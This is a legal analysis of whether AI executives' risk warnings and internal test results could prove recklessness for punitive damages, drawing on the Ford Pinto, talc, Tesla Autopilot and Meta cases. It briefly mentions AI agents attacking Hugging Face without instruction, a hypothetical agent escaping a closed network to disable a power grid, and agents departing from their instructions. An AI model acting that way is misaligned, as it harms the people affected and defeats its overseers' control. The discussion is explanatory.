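A company will also find it much harder to claim that it could not have known about a risk once somebody there has looked into it. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account months earlier. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet the company's threshold for doing so. On those facts, OpenAI would have to argue that its staff honestly thought the threat was remote, which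 is an argument about how large they believed the risk was.

### An opinion about the far future

The defence would say that an estimate of the size of the risk isn't awareness of any fact. Nobody has examined the AI of 2035 as the mechanic examined the haulage owner's brakes, so a person who gives the chance that it will ruin civilisation is offering an opinion, much like a forecast of that year's oil price. *Farmer* requires a defendant to know facts and draw an inference from them, and on this view the executive had no facts to draw it from.

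However, recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be aware of a risk without knowing that anything will happen. In *Borden v. United States* (2021), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the risk "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood". A man who points a revolver with one bullet in it at somebody's head and pulls the trigger is reckless, even though he knows only the probability that it will fire. A sincere estimate of danger is therefore close to what the plaintiff has to prove. But the man with the revolver knows how many chambers it has, while an executive's estimate of 25 per cent may be little more than a hunch.

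In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a statement of opinion implies about the speaker's basis for it. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. The registration statement for its public share offering said the company believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others were lawful. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from manufacturers, and investors sued under section 11 of the Securities Act.

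The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who gives an opinion asserts at least the fact that he holds it. An opinion can also mislead investors by leaving out facts about how the speaker reached it. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may mislead them if it never consulted a lawyer or knows that the government disagrees.

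*Omnicare* is useful here, but only as an analogy, because section 11 liability depends on what a reasonable investor would understand, while recklessness depends on what the defendant knew. Under *Omnicare*, anyone who states an opinion asserts one fact, that they believe it, and that belief is a large part of what a plaintiff wants from Amodei's estimate. The rest depends on how he arrived at the number, so a lawyer questioning him would ask. If he replied that it came partly from how Anthropic's own models had behaved in tests, the plaintiff could use his answer to find specific facts, with dates and reports. The plaintiff would have little more than a sincere opinion if the number came from reading history and talking to other worried people.

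The Court also expected more care from a registration statement than from everyday remarks. By that reasoning, the warning in Anthropic's S-1 about catastrophic incidents implies that someone had looked into the matter, while a figure Amodei gave on stage implies much less inquiry.

### Experts disagree

The defence can add that nobody knows how to measure this risk, and can point to how widely experts' estimates differ. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.01 per cent, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it above 99 per cent.

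Larger groups disagree less, but they still disagree a lot. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on AI gave a 3 per cent chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, was 0.38 per cent. Months of argument between the two groups barely narrowed the gap.

Estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group, asked only about this happening because people could not control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although the narrower danger can't be more likely than the broader one. A defence lawyer could reasonably question whether a jury should treat such answers as knowledge.

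If an executive's estimate of the risk was speculative, that is a good reason to stop a plaintiff's expert from telling the jury that the risk was 5 per cent, because Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. It is a weaker answer to evidence of what the executive believed. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), two supermarket chains had allegedly overcharged government health programmes for drugs. They argued that the rule on prices was ambiguous, so they couldn't have known that their claims were false. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument, holding that the companies' knowledge depended on what they believed when they submitted the claims, not on a reasonable reading that their lawyers thought of later.

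In *SuperValu*, the Court imagined a road sign that told motorists to drive only at reasonable speeds. A driver might honestly not know what that meant. But if a police officer had told him that morning that anything over 50 miles an hour was unreasonable, and all the cars around him were doing 48, he could hardly rely on the sign's vagueness. Likewise, an executive who has published an estimate of 25 per cent can't rely on LeCun's 0.01 per cent unless he had come to agree with LeCun before the harm. The case is about fraud on the government, so courts hearing other kinds of claims would not have to follow it, but its reasoning fits any subjective test well.

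Disagreement among researchers helps the defence more in a civil court that asks whether the danger was obvious. If respected researchers think a risk is negligible, it is hard to argue that every reasonable company must have seen it. The executive's own belief matters less under that test, so his estimate would also help the plaintiff less.

The disagreement is also mostly about extinction. LeCun and Yampolskiy could presumably agree that a tester got the model in the hospital example to shut down a simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts. They might still argue about how well a simulation predicts a real attack, but that disagreement is more manageable and closer to the scientific disputes that courts have handled in talc cases. The people who ran the test can usually help settle it.

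### Rhetoric, marketing or a plea for regulation

Perhaps the executives did not believe their own warnings. In October 2023 LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying", which he thought would help a few companies to control AI. Two years later David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A cynic could add that calling a product dangerous attracts investors by making it sound powerful.

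Some of the remarks do sound like performance. In 2015 Altman predicted that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and reportedly added that in the meantime there would be great companies. People who expect the world to end soon don't usually talk about it so lightly. A judge or jury could easily conclude that he was joking to a conference audience, in which case the remark would be almost no evidence that he believed the prediction.

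The argument is much less attractive for the more serious statements. Altman and Amodei both testified to the Senate under oath. A lawyer who told jurors that Amodei's warning of a "substantial risk" of a large-scale biological attack was a sales pitch would be telling them that Amodei had misled Congress. Anthropic's S-1 registration statement creates a similar difficulty, because under *Omnicare* a company that states an opinion there that it doesn't hold has made a false statement of fact. Investors would struggle to prove that an exaggerated warning had cost them money, but no company that has just filed to sell shares would want to raise the issue.

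Consumer advertising doesn't fit the marketing theory very well either. The Florida Attorney General describes OpenAI's campaigns as promoting ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm and growing a family tamale business, and quotes Altman comparing GPT-5 to a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida complains that these advertisements did not even mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. If fear was part of OpenAI's marketing, it was probably aimed at a different audience from these consumers.

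Warnings about AI's dangers may well have helped developers attract investors and staff. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Musk, already famous for worrying about AI, later funded OpenAI, and then alleged in court that Altman had preyed on his concern about its dangers. If OpenAI now told a jury that the early warnings were a pitch, it would be agreeing with Musk, whom it had just beaten at trial. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, has publicly said that the danger of advanced AI is a main reason it exists. A company that has hired people and raised money with the help of such warnings may find it hard to disown those warnings.

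A company's conduct can also show whether its leaders meant what they said, particularly if it involved a sacrifice. OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026, which Walker and Lotz reported, is good evidence of sincerity, because few companies would hold back their best product to support a claim they didn't believe. Altman's stock of antibiotics and gas masks is weaker evidence, because he had also been thinking about viruses and nuclear war.

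The resources a company gives to safety can be harder to interpret. If OpenAI gave its superalignment team only a small fraction of the computing power it had promised, as Florida alleges, a plaintiff would say that the company recognised a danger and then neglected it. But leaders who had never believed the announcement would probably also have given the team little. The shortfall alone can't settle which explanation is right, though an email in which somebody explained it might.

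Florida has tried to use OpenAI's calls for regulation against it. Stan reported that Uthmeier said Altman could join the state's request to the court if he "meant what he said about slowing down". But Altman may have meant it and think a slowdown is useless unless rivals slow down too. Whether he wants one company restrained or all of them matters little for proving that he knew the risk, as long as he considers his own company dangerous.

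OpenAI has a constitutional right to ask the government for rules, and it might object on that ground to the use of its statements as evidence. But in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. A better objection, on policy grounds, is that if every honest warning to a legislature becomes an exhibit in a later lawsuit, executives will give fewer honest warnings and legislators will have to rely on less honest ones.

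### Old words and newer tests

Liability depends on whether the defendant disregarded a risk at the time of the conduct that caused harm, so the date of a warning matters. The defence can argue that a remark from 2015, or even 2023, was a guess by somebody who had never seen the model in the case, and that the company has since built the model, tested it and found the risk acceptable. Suppose the haulage owner once said that he didn't trust a certain make of lorry, and then paid for a full inspection, which the lorry passed. If the brakes failed the next day, a jury would learn far more about his state of mind from the inspection than from the old remark.

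In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released smaller versions first, watched what people did with them, and released the full model that November, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A plaintiff who quoted the February warning to prove what OpenAI believed in December would be misleading the court.

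Newer test results can replace an old warning only if they are about the same danger. Passing biological weapons tests doesn't show that a model won't harm suicidal users. The plaintiff should also check whether the executive's estimate fell as the tests came in. Amodei's estimate was between 10 and 25 per cent in October 2023 and 25 per cent in September 2025. Anthropic released and tested several generations of Claude in between, but the results apparently didn't reassure him much. He could answer that his figure had always been about later and more powerful systems, which may be true, but then he couldn't also say that testing had made it out of date.

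The age of a warning can also help the plaintiff, because years of consistent warnings make it harder to dismiss one of them as a passing thought. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for "nearly a decade", and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state may be referring to a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which OpenAI helped to write. But that report was mainly about people using AI to attack others, and nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI could fairly argue that its warnings were about a different kind of attacker.

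This argument doesn't work for some of the most recent statements. Slashdot notes that Florida's motion cites Christiano's warning about loss of control, which he gave only in September 2026. If an OpenAI agent hurts somebody in January 2027, nobody will be able to say that the warning dates from the company's early years. OpenAI would have to rely on the other arguments, including the one about whether a board member speaks for it.

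### The company took precautions

The last of the four questions is whether the developer responded adequately. The defence would argue that recklessness means disregarding a risk, and that a company which spends heavily on tests, monitors and filters has not disregarded it. This is probably the defence's most important argument. Under *Farmer*, a reasonable response defeats liability even if the harm still happens. The argument also lets the company's lawyers admit that its leaders were worried, which helps if those leaders have already said so publicly.

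OpenAI took this approach in its reply to California. Its spokesman, Pusateri, told Boone that the company's steps since the Hugging Face attack included a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals. In September, he responded to Florida's motion by telling reporters that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". No written opposition to that motion appears to have become public by early December.

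Most of the steps that Pusateri listed came after July 2026, so they can't show how seriously OpenAI took the risk before the attack. The safeguards that existed then are more relevant, but the two sides describe them very differently. California alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while it experiments. OpenAI has a good reason to do some of this, because a test of the most harmful things a model can do is useless if the model keeps refusing to try them. In that kind of test, the main precaution is the barrier between the model and the internet. The case for conscious disregard therefore depends on whether somebody knew the barrier was failing and continued anyway.

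A precaution also has to address the danger that the defendant knew about. If the mechanic tells the haulage owner that his brakes may fail and the owner buys expensive new tyres instead, he has spent money on safety but still disregarded the warning. A developer that knows criminals are using stolen accounts can't rely on a filter that it switches off for those accounts. A jury can learn very little from a developer's total safety spending about whether it addressed the danger it knew about.

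Precautions are also evidence of awareness, because people don't usually guard against dangers they haven't noticed. A developer that points to its hospital safeguards can't also say that nobody had thought of hospitals. It will often still be right to concede awareness, because a subjective test protects staff who honestly believed the safeguards would work, even if that belief was careless. The plaintiff then needs a document showing that the staff knew the safeguards were inadequate.

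### Others would have built it anyway

Altman's 2015 email to Musk contains an early version of the last argument. If AI is coming whatever one company does, a company can't reduce the risk by staying out, but may make the result safer by taking part. This argument is about whether the risk was justified, and it has some force because under the Model Penal Code that depends partly on the purpose of taking the risk. Trying to keep a dangerous technology out of worse hands is a respectable purpose.

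A developer who argues that a rival would have built the model anyway also concedes the awareness that the rest of the defence tries to deny, because nobody needs that argument unless they think the model is dangerous. The argument is also about whether to build such models at all, while a lawsuit is usually about a much narrower decision. The existence of Google may explain why OpenAI built an advanced model, but it does not explain why the developer in the hospital example could not spend another week adding an identity check, unless the company can show that a rival was about to release something worse that same week.

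The argument is harder to answer when it rests on industry practice. Recklessness under the Code requires a gross deviation from the way a law-abiding person would behave, and a company that did what all of its competitors did may not seem to have deviated much. Pusateri's remark about a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified gives this argument some support. Courts don't let an industry set its own standard completely. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners provided them. But that was a negligence case, which didn't require a gross deviation. Even a jury that thought the whole industry was careless might hesitate to find that one company had grossly deviated from reasonable conduct.

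### Adding a test result or an incident

The arguments fare very differently once the plaintiff has specific evidence. Suppose the plaintiff in the hospital case starts with an executive's statement that there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster. She then obtains the tester's report that stolen accounts defeated the safeguards in 14 of 20 attempts, and proof that the executive read it before the release.

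| Argument | Against the estimate alone | With the test report added |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, model or victim | Usually succeeds | Fails, because the report describes this kind of attack by this model |
| Opinion about the far future | Fails if the estimate was sincere, but exposes its lack of facts | Fails, because the report records a fact about the present |
| Experts disagree | Good if the test is whether the risk was obvious, weaker if it is what the executive believed | Survives only as a dispute about what the simulation showed |
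| Rhetoric, marketing or a plea for regulation | Good for jokes, poor for sworn testimony | Largely irrelevant, because the tester was not addressing the public |
| Old and overtaken by tests | Good for remarks from 2015, poor for recent ones | Fails unless a later test found the problem fixed |
| The company took precautions | Strong | Survives, and may decide the case |
| Others would have built it | Weak, and concedes awareness | Weak, unless waiting for the fix would have made people less safe |

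An executive's estimate will therefore usually not be enough on its own, because the defendant can argue that it named no mechanism, model or victim. Even with a sincere, high estimate, the plaintiff still has to connect a disaster for society to one release, as in the calculation that reduced 25 per cent to 0.15. The precautions argument would often defeat the estimate as well, since nobody can judge whether a response was adequate to a danger that the executive never described.

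With the report in evidence, the defence has two good arguments left. It can say the executive honestly believed that the result of 14 out of 20 came from an artificial test and would not carry over to real hospitals, or that she honestly believed somebody had fixed the problem. Both arguments depend on what she and her staff wrote that week and have little to do with whether predictions about AI are speculative.

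An earlier incident can prove knowledge as well as the report does if it resembles the later harm and the right people heard of it in time. California seems to have built its case on that basis. Its lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as "science fiction fantasies" and allege instead that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a place with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. Florida's request for an injunction is more vulnerable to this defence. The state wrote that only "the grace of the Almighty" had so far kept OpenAI's agents from shutting down a power grid, and OpenAI could reply that no agent has shut one down.

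The executive's estimate is still useful even if the plaintiff has found stronger evidence. If the executive in the hospital case testified that she thought the tester's report was just a curiosity, because it had never occurred to her that software could hurt anyone on that scale, the plaintiff's lawyer could quote her own interviews to contradict her testimony.

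## How courts have treated the same kinds of evidence in other industries

Until a court decides what an AI developer knew, the best guide is how judges have treated crash tests, laboratory memos and chief executives' boasts in other industries. In the cases below, which involve a car, a baby powder, a driver-assistance system and social media, juries punished the company every time. Judges didn't always let the punishment stand, and their reasons are more useful than the size of the awards.

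When a company appeals against a verdict, the judges mostly ask whether reasonable jurors could have reached it, and they read the evidence in the winner's favour. An opinion upholding a verdict therefore shows how much evidence is enough for jurors to infer that a company knew of a risk, but it doesn't prove that the company's managers actually knew.

### Ford's crash tests

On May 28, 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 miles an hour, and the Pinto caught fire. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns.

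Ford had already seen the Pinto's fuel tank fail in its own tests, according to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). When engineers ran a production Pinto into a barrier at 21 miles an hour, a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel got into the driver's compartment. Ford also tested a Pinto with two extra reinforcing members, which didn't leak at 20 miles an hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank safe in a crash like the one in the case.

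The plaintiffs could also show who knew. Engineers had passed the test results up the chain of command to the vice presidents who approved the car. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top management went ahead knowing that the tank could rupture at low speed and that the fixes were cheap. His successor admitted that the results had gone to his superiors. In April 1971, six months before Ford built Gray's car, engineers presented a report, exhibit 125, at a meeting chaired by a vice president. It recommended putting off protective "flak suits" or bladders for the tanks of all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976, which would save $20.9 million.

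The court found substantial evidence of "conscious disregard" of the probability that customers would get hurt. The documents were unusually strong evidence for the plaintiff because the tests covered the same part of the same car, at about the speed of the accident, and the people who decided to go ahead had the results.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

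The trial judge told jurors they could infer malice from Ford's conscious disregard of the "possible results" of its conduct. Ford objected that this would condemn almost any design decision, since a safer design is almost always possible. The appeals court agreed that the rule should refer to the probability of injury, but upheld the verdict because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain. An AI developer would make the same objection to a plaintiff who relied on a system card's long list of things that could conceivably go wrong.

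The court in Grimshaw refused to require clear and convincing proof of malice, but California's legislature has since required it, so a plaintiff today would need stronger evidence than Grimshaw did. California also doesn't allow punitive damages in a wrongful death claim, so Gray's family could not ask for any. Her estate could have, because she lived for three days after the crash. If a hospital's computers went down and a patient died at once, the patient's relatives could prove everything that Grimshaw proved and still receive only compensation.

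### The memo that most people remember

The Pinto case is famous for a different document, a cost calculation. In the popular account, Ford calculated that accepting burn deaths and injuries would be cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel tank, and a jury punished the company for it.

Ford's analysts wrote the memo containing the $11 figure in 1973, after Grimshaw's accident, about a federal proposal on fuel leaks when cars roll over. They estimated that modifying 12.5 million cars and light trucks, from every manufacturer, would cost $137 million, or about $11 each. They compared this with a benefit of $49.5 million from preventing 180 deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year, using values from the federal safety regulator. A 1977 article in the magazine *Mother Jones* made the memo notorious. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the story in a 1991 article. According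 to a summary of his article on the legal blog Overlawyered, the memo was about American cars in general, not the Pinto.

The memo can't show what Ford knew about the Pinto's tank in 1971, because it dates from a different time and covers a different kind of accident and a different set of cars. This doesn't clear Ford, though, because Exhibit 125 covered Ford's own cars, including the Pinto, and proposed delaying a part that cost $4 to $8. The court inferred that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits", a phrase that has probably helped people to confuse the two documents.

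AI companies will produce both kinds of document. A policy team's paper estimating the costs and benefits of a proposed AI law resembles the 1973 memo, even if it sounds cold. Minutes of a release meeting at which managers postponed a cheap fix for a known fault in the model would be much more like exhibit 125.

### Two verdicts on talc

Scientists in the litigation over Johnson's Baby Powder disagreed about whether the product was dangerous at all, whereas Ford's engineers did not disagree about whether the fuel tank leaked. In the baby powder cases, appeals courts in California and Missouri reached opposite results on punitive damages within a year.

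Eva Echeverria used talcum powder from the age of 11 and learned in 2007 that she had ovarian cancer. In 2017 a Los Angeles jury awarded her $70 million in compensation and $347 million in punitive damages against Johnson & Johnson and the subsidiary that made the powder. The trial judge overturned the whole verdict. In *Echeverria v. Johnson & Johnson* (2019), the California Court of Appeal upheld the decision to overturn the punitive damages and allowed only a new trial for negligence against the subsidiary.

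Echeverria's lawyers had many internal documents. A 1975 letter on company notepaper had the subject line "Talc in the Ovaries". In 1997 an outside consultant warned that if the talc industry denied any association with cancer, the public might come to see it like the cigarette industry. Later emails discussed a project to "defend talc". The court accepted that the subsidiary knew of studies linking talc to ovarian cancer, and that jurors could infer that its only response was to try to avoid that conclusion.

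This wasn't enough because the science was unsettled. In 2006 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had rated genital use of talc only as "possibly" carcinogenic. Echeverria's own epidemiology expert had chaired the group that reviewed talc, and he too had thought the evidence insufficient at the time. He changed his mind largely because of a study published in 2013, six years after her diagnosis. The cancer specialist who testified that talc had caused Echeverria's illness had never warned her other patients about talc before the lawsuit. The 1997 consultant had also thought the industry had powerful arguments that the studies were inconclusive.

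The judges also found no evidence that the subsidiary knew anything about the danger that outside scientists did not. The court said jurors could reasonably think it was negligent to wait for the experts to agree, but the waiting was not clear and convincing proof of despicable conduct.

Most of the jury's award, $408 million, was against the parent company, Johnson & Johnson. The claim against it failed because it had stopped making the powder in 1967, several years before anyone investigated a link with ovarian cancer. Its later letters could not prove that it had known of the danger while it was still the manufacturer.

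In Missouri, 22 women with ovarian cancer argued instead that Johnson & Johnson's talc contained asbestos. Asbestos was already widely known to be dangerous, so their lawyers could focus on what the company had found in its own product. The opinion in *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020) goes through the company's files decade by decade. In a 1969 memo, a company scientist advised keeping the use of talc containing tremolite, a mineral that can take the form of asbestos, to "an absolute minimum" until there was evidence that it was harmless. In the early 1970s, a laboratory the company had hired confirmed tremolite in samples of its products. The company once said on its website that its talc products had "always" been free of asbestos, and later deleted the word "always".

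The most damaging evidence concerned the choice of test. The company knew of a concentration method that made small amounts of asbestos much easier to find by spinning talc in a heavy liquid, so that the asbestos sank and the talc floated. In its own documents, the company described this method as likely to be "too sensitive", and it urged the federal regulator to adopt a less sensitive one. The company wrote in an internal note, "We deliberately have not included a concentration technique", because including one would not serve its interests worldwide.

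Johnson & Johnson replied that many laboratories and agencies had found no asbestos in its powder, and that its testing met or exceeded industry standards. The Missouri court held that following an industry standard doesn't rule out punitive damages. The defence was weaker still because there was evidence that the company had influenced the standard. The judges distinguished the California decision because Echeverria had not presented evidence of asbestos in the samples or of an effort to promote a weaker test.

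The Missouri jury had awarded $550 million in compensation and $4.14 billion in punitive damages. The appeals court left $500 million of the compensation in place but reduced the punitive damages to about $1.6 billion. It lacked jurisdiction over some of the out-of-state women's claims and cut the punitive awards in proportion, so the reduction had nothing to do with what the company knew. The state's highest court declined to take the case in November 2020 (Supreme Court of Missouri's *Ingham v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020)), and the U.S. Supreme Court later refused to hear it too (CertPool's *Johnson & Johnson, et al. v. Gail L. Ingham, et al*).

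The legal standards also differed. Missouri allows punitive damages for "complete indifference" to safety, and in negligence cases it is enough that the company had reason to know of a high probability of injury. California requires despicable conduct and awareness of the probable danger, so a plaintiff there can lose on punitive damages even when the talc contained asbestos. In 2022 a California appeals court reversed a $3 million punitive award against the company that supplied the talc in Old Spice powder because the plaintiff had not shown that the supplier acted with malice, oppression or fraud, according to Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *California Court of Appeal Reverses $3,000,000 Punitive Damages Award*.

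The Missouri court also drew a generous inference when it said that jurors could find that the company knew its talc caused ovarian cancer. The memos are good evidence that staff knew about asbestos in the talc and thought it might be dangerous, but much weaker evidence that anybody had ovarian cancer in mind.

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe at least as much as they did about talc, so a developer would cite the California case. But its lawyers would struggle to say that outsiders had the same information, because developers test their models before anyone else can use them and often redact what they find. The Missouri case shows how a plaintiff could avoid the scientific disagreement by proving something narrower about the product. It also shows how dangerous it is for a company to explain in writing why it prefers a weaker test. A developer may choose a quick evaluation over a thorough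 one because it has 40 models to test and a limited budget. But if an engineer writes that the thorough one "would find too much", a jury will probably conclude that the developer chose the quick one to avoid learning about the risk.

### Elon Musk's claims about Autopilot

The executive in the next case had praised his technology rather than warned about it. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and brake but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

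In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

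The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot more than it deserved. In 2016 Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a conference that its cars could already drive more safely than a person. A Tesla video from that year stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

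A boast by itself is weak evidence that the speaker knew of a risk. If Musk sincerely believed that the car drove better than people do, he had not recognised the danger, which would help Tesla under a subjective test. The staged video is more damaging to Tesla because whoever staged it had reason to know that the car could not yet do what viewers saw. The plaintiffs also had evidence of earlier accidents, and the judge let the jury hear it despite Tesla's objection that the accidents were not similar enough, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Once a company knows that drivers have crashed while relying on a system, its leader's praise for the system appears to add to the danger.

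After the trial, Tesla argued that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury (Electrek (2026)). The argument had some basis, since the judge had criticised the plaintiffs before trial as "misleading" and "manipulative" for quoting statements out of context, according to Hanson Bridgett. Tesla also denied showing reckless disregard for human life. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's motion, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury did not have to say which evidence persuaded it to award punitive damages, so nobody can tell how much Musk's statements contributed.

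Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July supporting the company, lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. This is not a strong argument about whether Tesla knew of the danger, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, and a company can be fully aware of a danger that a careless customer then triggers. An AI developer whose customer attacked a hospital would make the same argument, and the same reasoning would apply.

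Tesla may owe less even if it loses on liability. It says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to the entire $129 million in compensation, including McGee's share, so the full award stands (Michigan Public (2025)).

James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who sued OpenAI in June, is among the officials asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla. In a July 9 brief that Alabama and Georgia joined, he asks for judgment for Tesla or a new trial, or failing that, a reduction of the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the Eleventh Circuit narrows Florida's law on punitive damages at his request, OpenAI can cite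 the decision against him, although a state court doesn't have to accept a federal court's reading of Florida law.

### Meta's research on teenagers

Social media companies resemble AI developers more closely than carmakers do, because they constantly change their products, serve huge numbers of people and employ researchers to study the effects. In a 2019 presentation, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. After the slide leaked, Meta pointed out that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues. Like the Pinto memo, the slide had been widely cited as showing more than it did.

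In another study, in 2020, Meta researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project. In a brief that became public in November 2025, school districts suing the company quoted one employee who thought the study had shown a causal effect, and another who compared keeping quiet about it to the conduct of tobacco companies. Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed, since people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better without it.

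That is a reasonable scientific objection, but it is a weaker answer to the question of awareness, because a company can doubt a study and still learn from it that there may be a danger. The obvious next step would have been a better study. The decision to stop looks innocent if Meta's managers made it because they thought the question had no good answer, but if they made it because they feared the answer, it looks more like Johnson & Johnson's choice of a less sensitive test.

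Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said that using Instagram and YouTube from childhood had damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial, and the settlements don't establish what either company knew. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, went to trial, where Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes in her life. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. It also found malice, oppression or fraud, and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

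A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about how safe children were on its platforms. Its complaint quoted a 2021 internal estimate that about 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Facebook and Instagram. Such an estimate is statistical knowledge in Kenneth Simons's sense, and the state objected that Meta's public assurances didn't match its internal figures.

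Meta said after both verdicts that it disagreed and would appeal. The Los Angeles verdict is more relevant to recklessness, but a finding of malice doesn't show which document led to it. The plaintiffs used internal research to argue both that the apps hurt teenagers and that Meta knew. Research on groups of users is better suited to proving that Meta knew. A survey can't establish that Instagram caused one woman's depression, but it can show that the company had reason to worry about girls like her. An appeals court that followed the California talc decision would also notice that much of this research, unlike the talc studies, was unavailable to outside scientists until somebody leaked it or a court released it.

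### Where an unprecedented catastrophe would differ

| Case | Had the harm already appeared? | What the company had learned | Punitive damages awarded, and what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw* (Ford) | Yes, in the company's own crash tests | This car's tank could rupture at 21 miles an hour | $125 million, cut to $3.5 million |
| *Echeverria* (talc, California) | Disputed by scientists | Published studies had found an association | $347 million, cut to nothing |
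| *Ingham* (talc, Missouri) | Asbestos was a known danger | Its own talc contained asbestos, according to the plaintiffs' evidence | $4.14 billion, cut to about $1.6 billion |
| *Benavides* (Tesla) | Yes, in earlier Autopilot crashes | Drivers had crashed while using the system | $200 million, under appeal |
| K.G.M. (Meta and YouTube) | Yes, in reports from teenagers | Some groups of users said the apps made them feel worse | $3 million from the jury; both companies said they would appeal |

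The size of a jury's award is a poor guide to the strength of the proof. The jury in Echeverria's case awarded nearly three times as much in punitive damages as the jury in Grimshaw's, on much weaker evidence, and she kept none of it. The two plaintiffs who persuaded an appeals court had evidence about the product itself, and neither needed to show that an executive had predicted a disaster.

Ford's case is the most encouraging for someone injured by a new kind of AI accident, because the finding that Ford knew of the danger rested on tests and did not require earlier deaths in Pintos. But a crash test reproduces nearly the whole accident. If fuel leaks into the driver's compartment during the test, a spark in a real crash would obviously burn the driver. An AI evaluation usually reproduces much less. Suppose a test shows that an agent can escape from a closed network, and two years later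 a similar agent escapes and disables a country's power grid. The developer knew that an agent could escape, but when it released the model, it could only predict whether an escaped agent would attack a grid and whether anybody could stop it in time. Its lawyers would compare those predictions to the disputed science in *Echeverria*.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer may have an unusual kind of evidence, a public statement in which the chief executive described something close to the catastrophe years in advance. Ford's managers did not publicly warn that their cars might burn people, and Musk had told the public that Tesla's cars were safer than human drivers. No court in these cases had to decide how much weight to give such a warning when the harm had never happened before.

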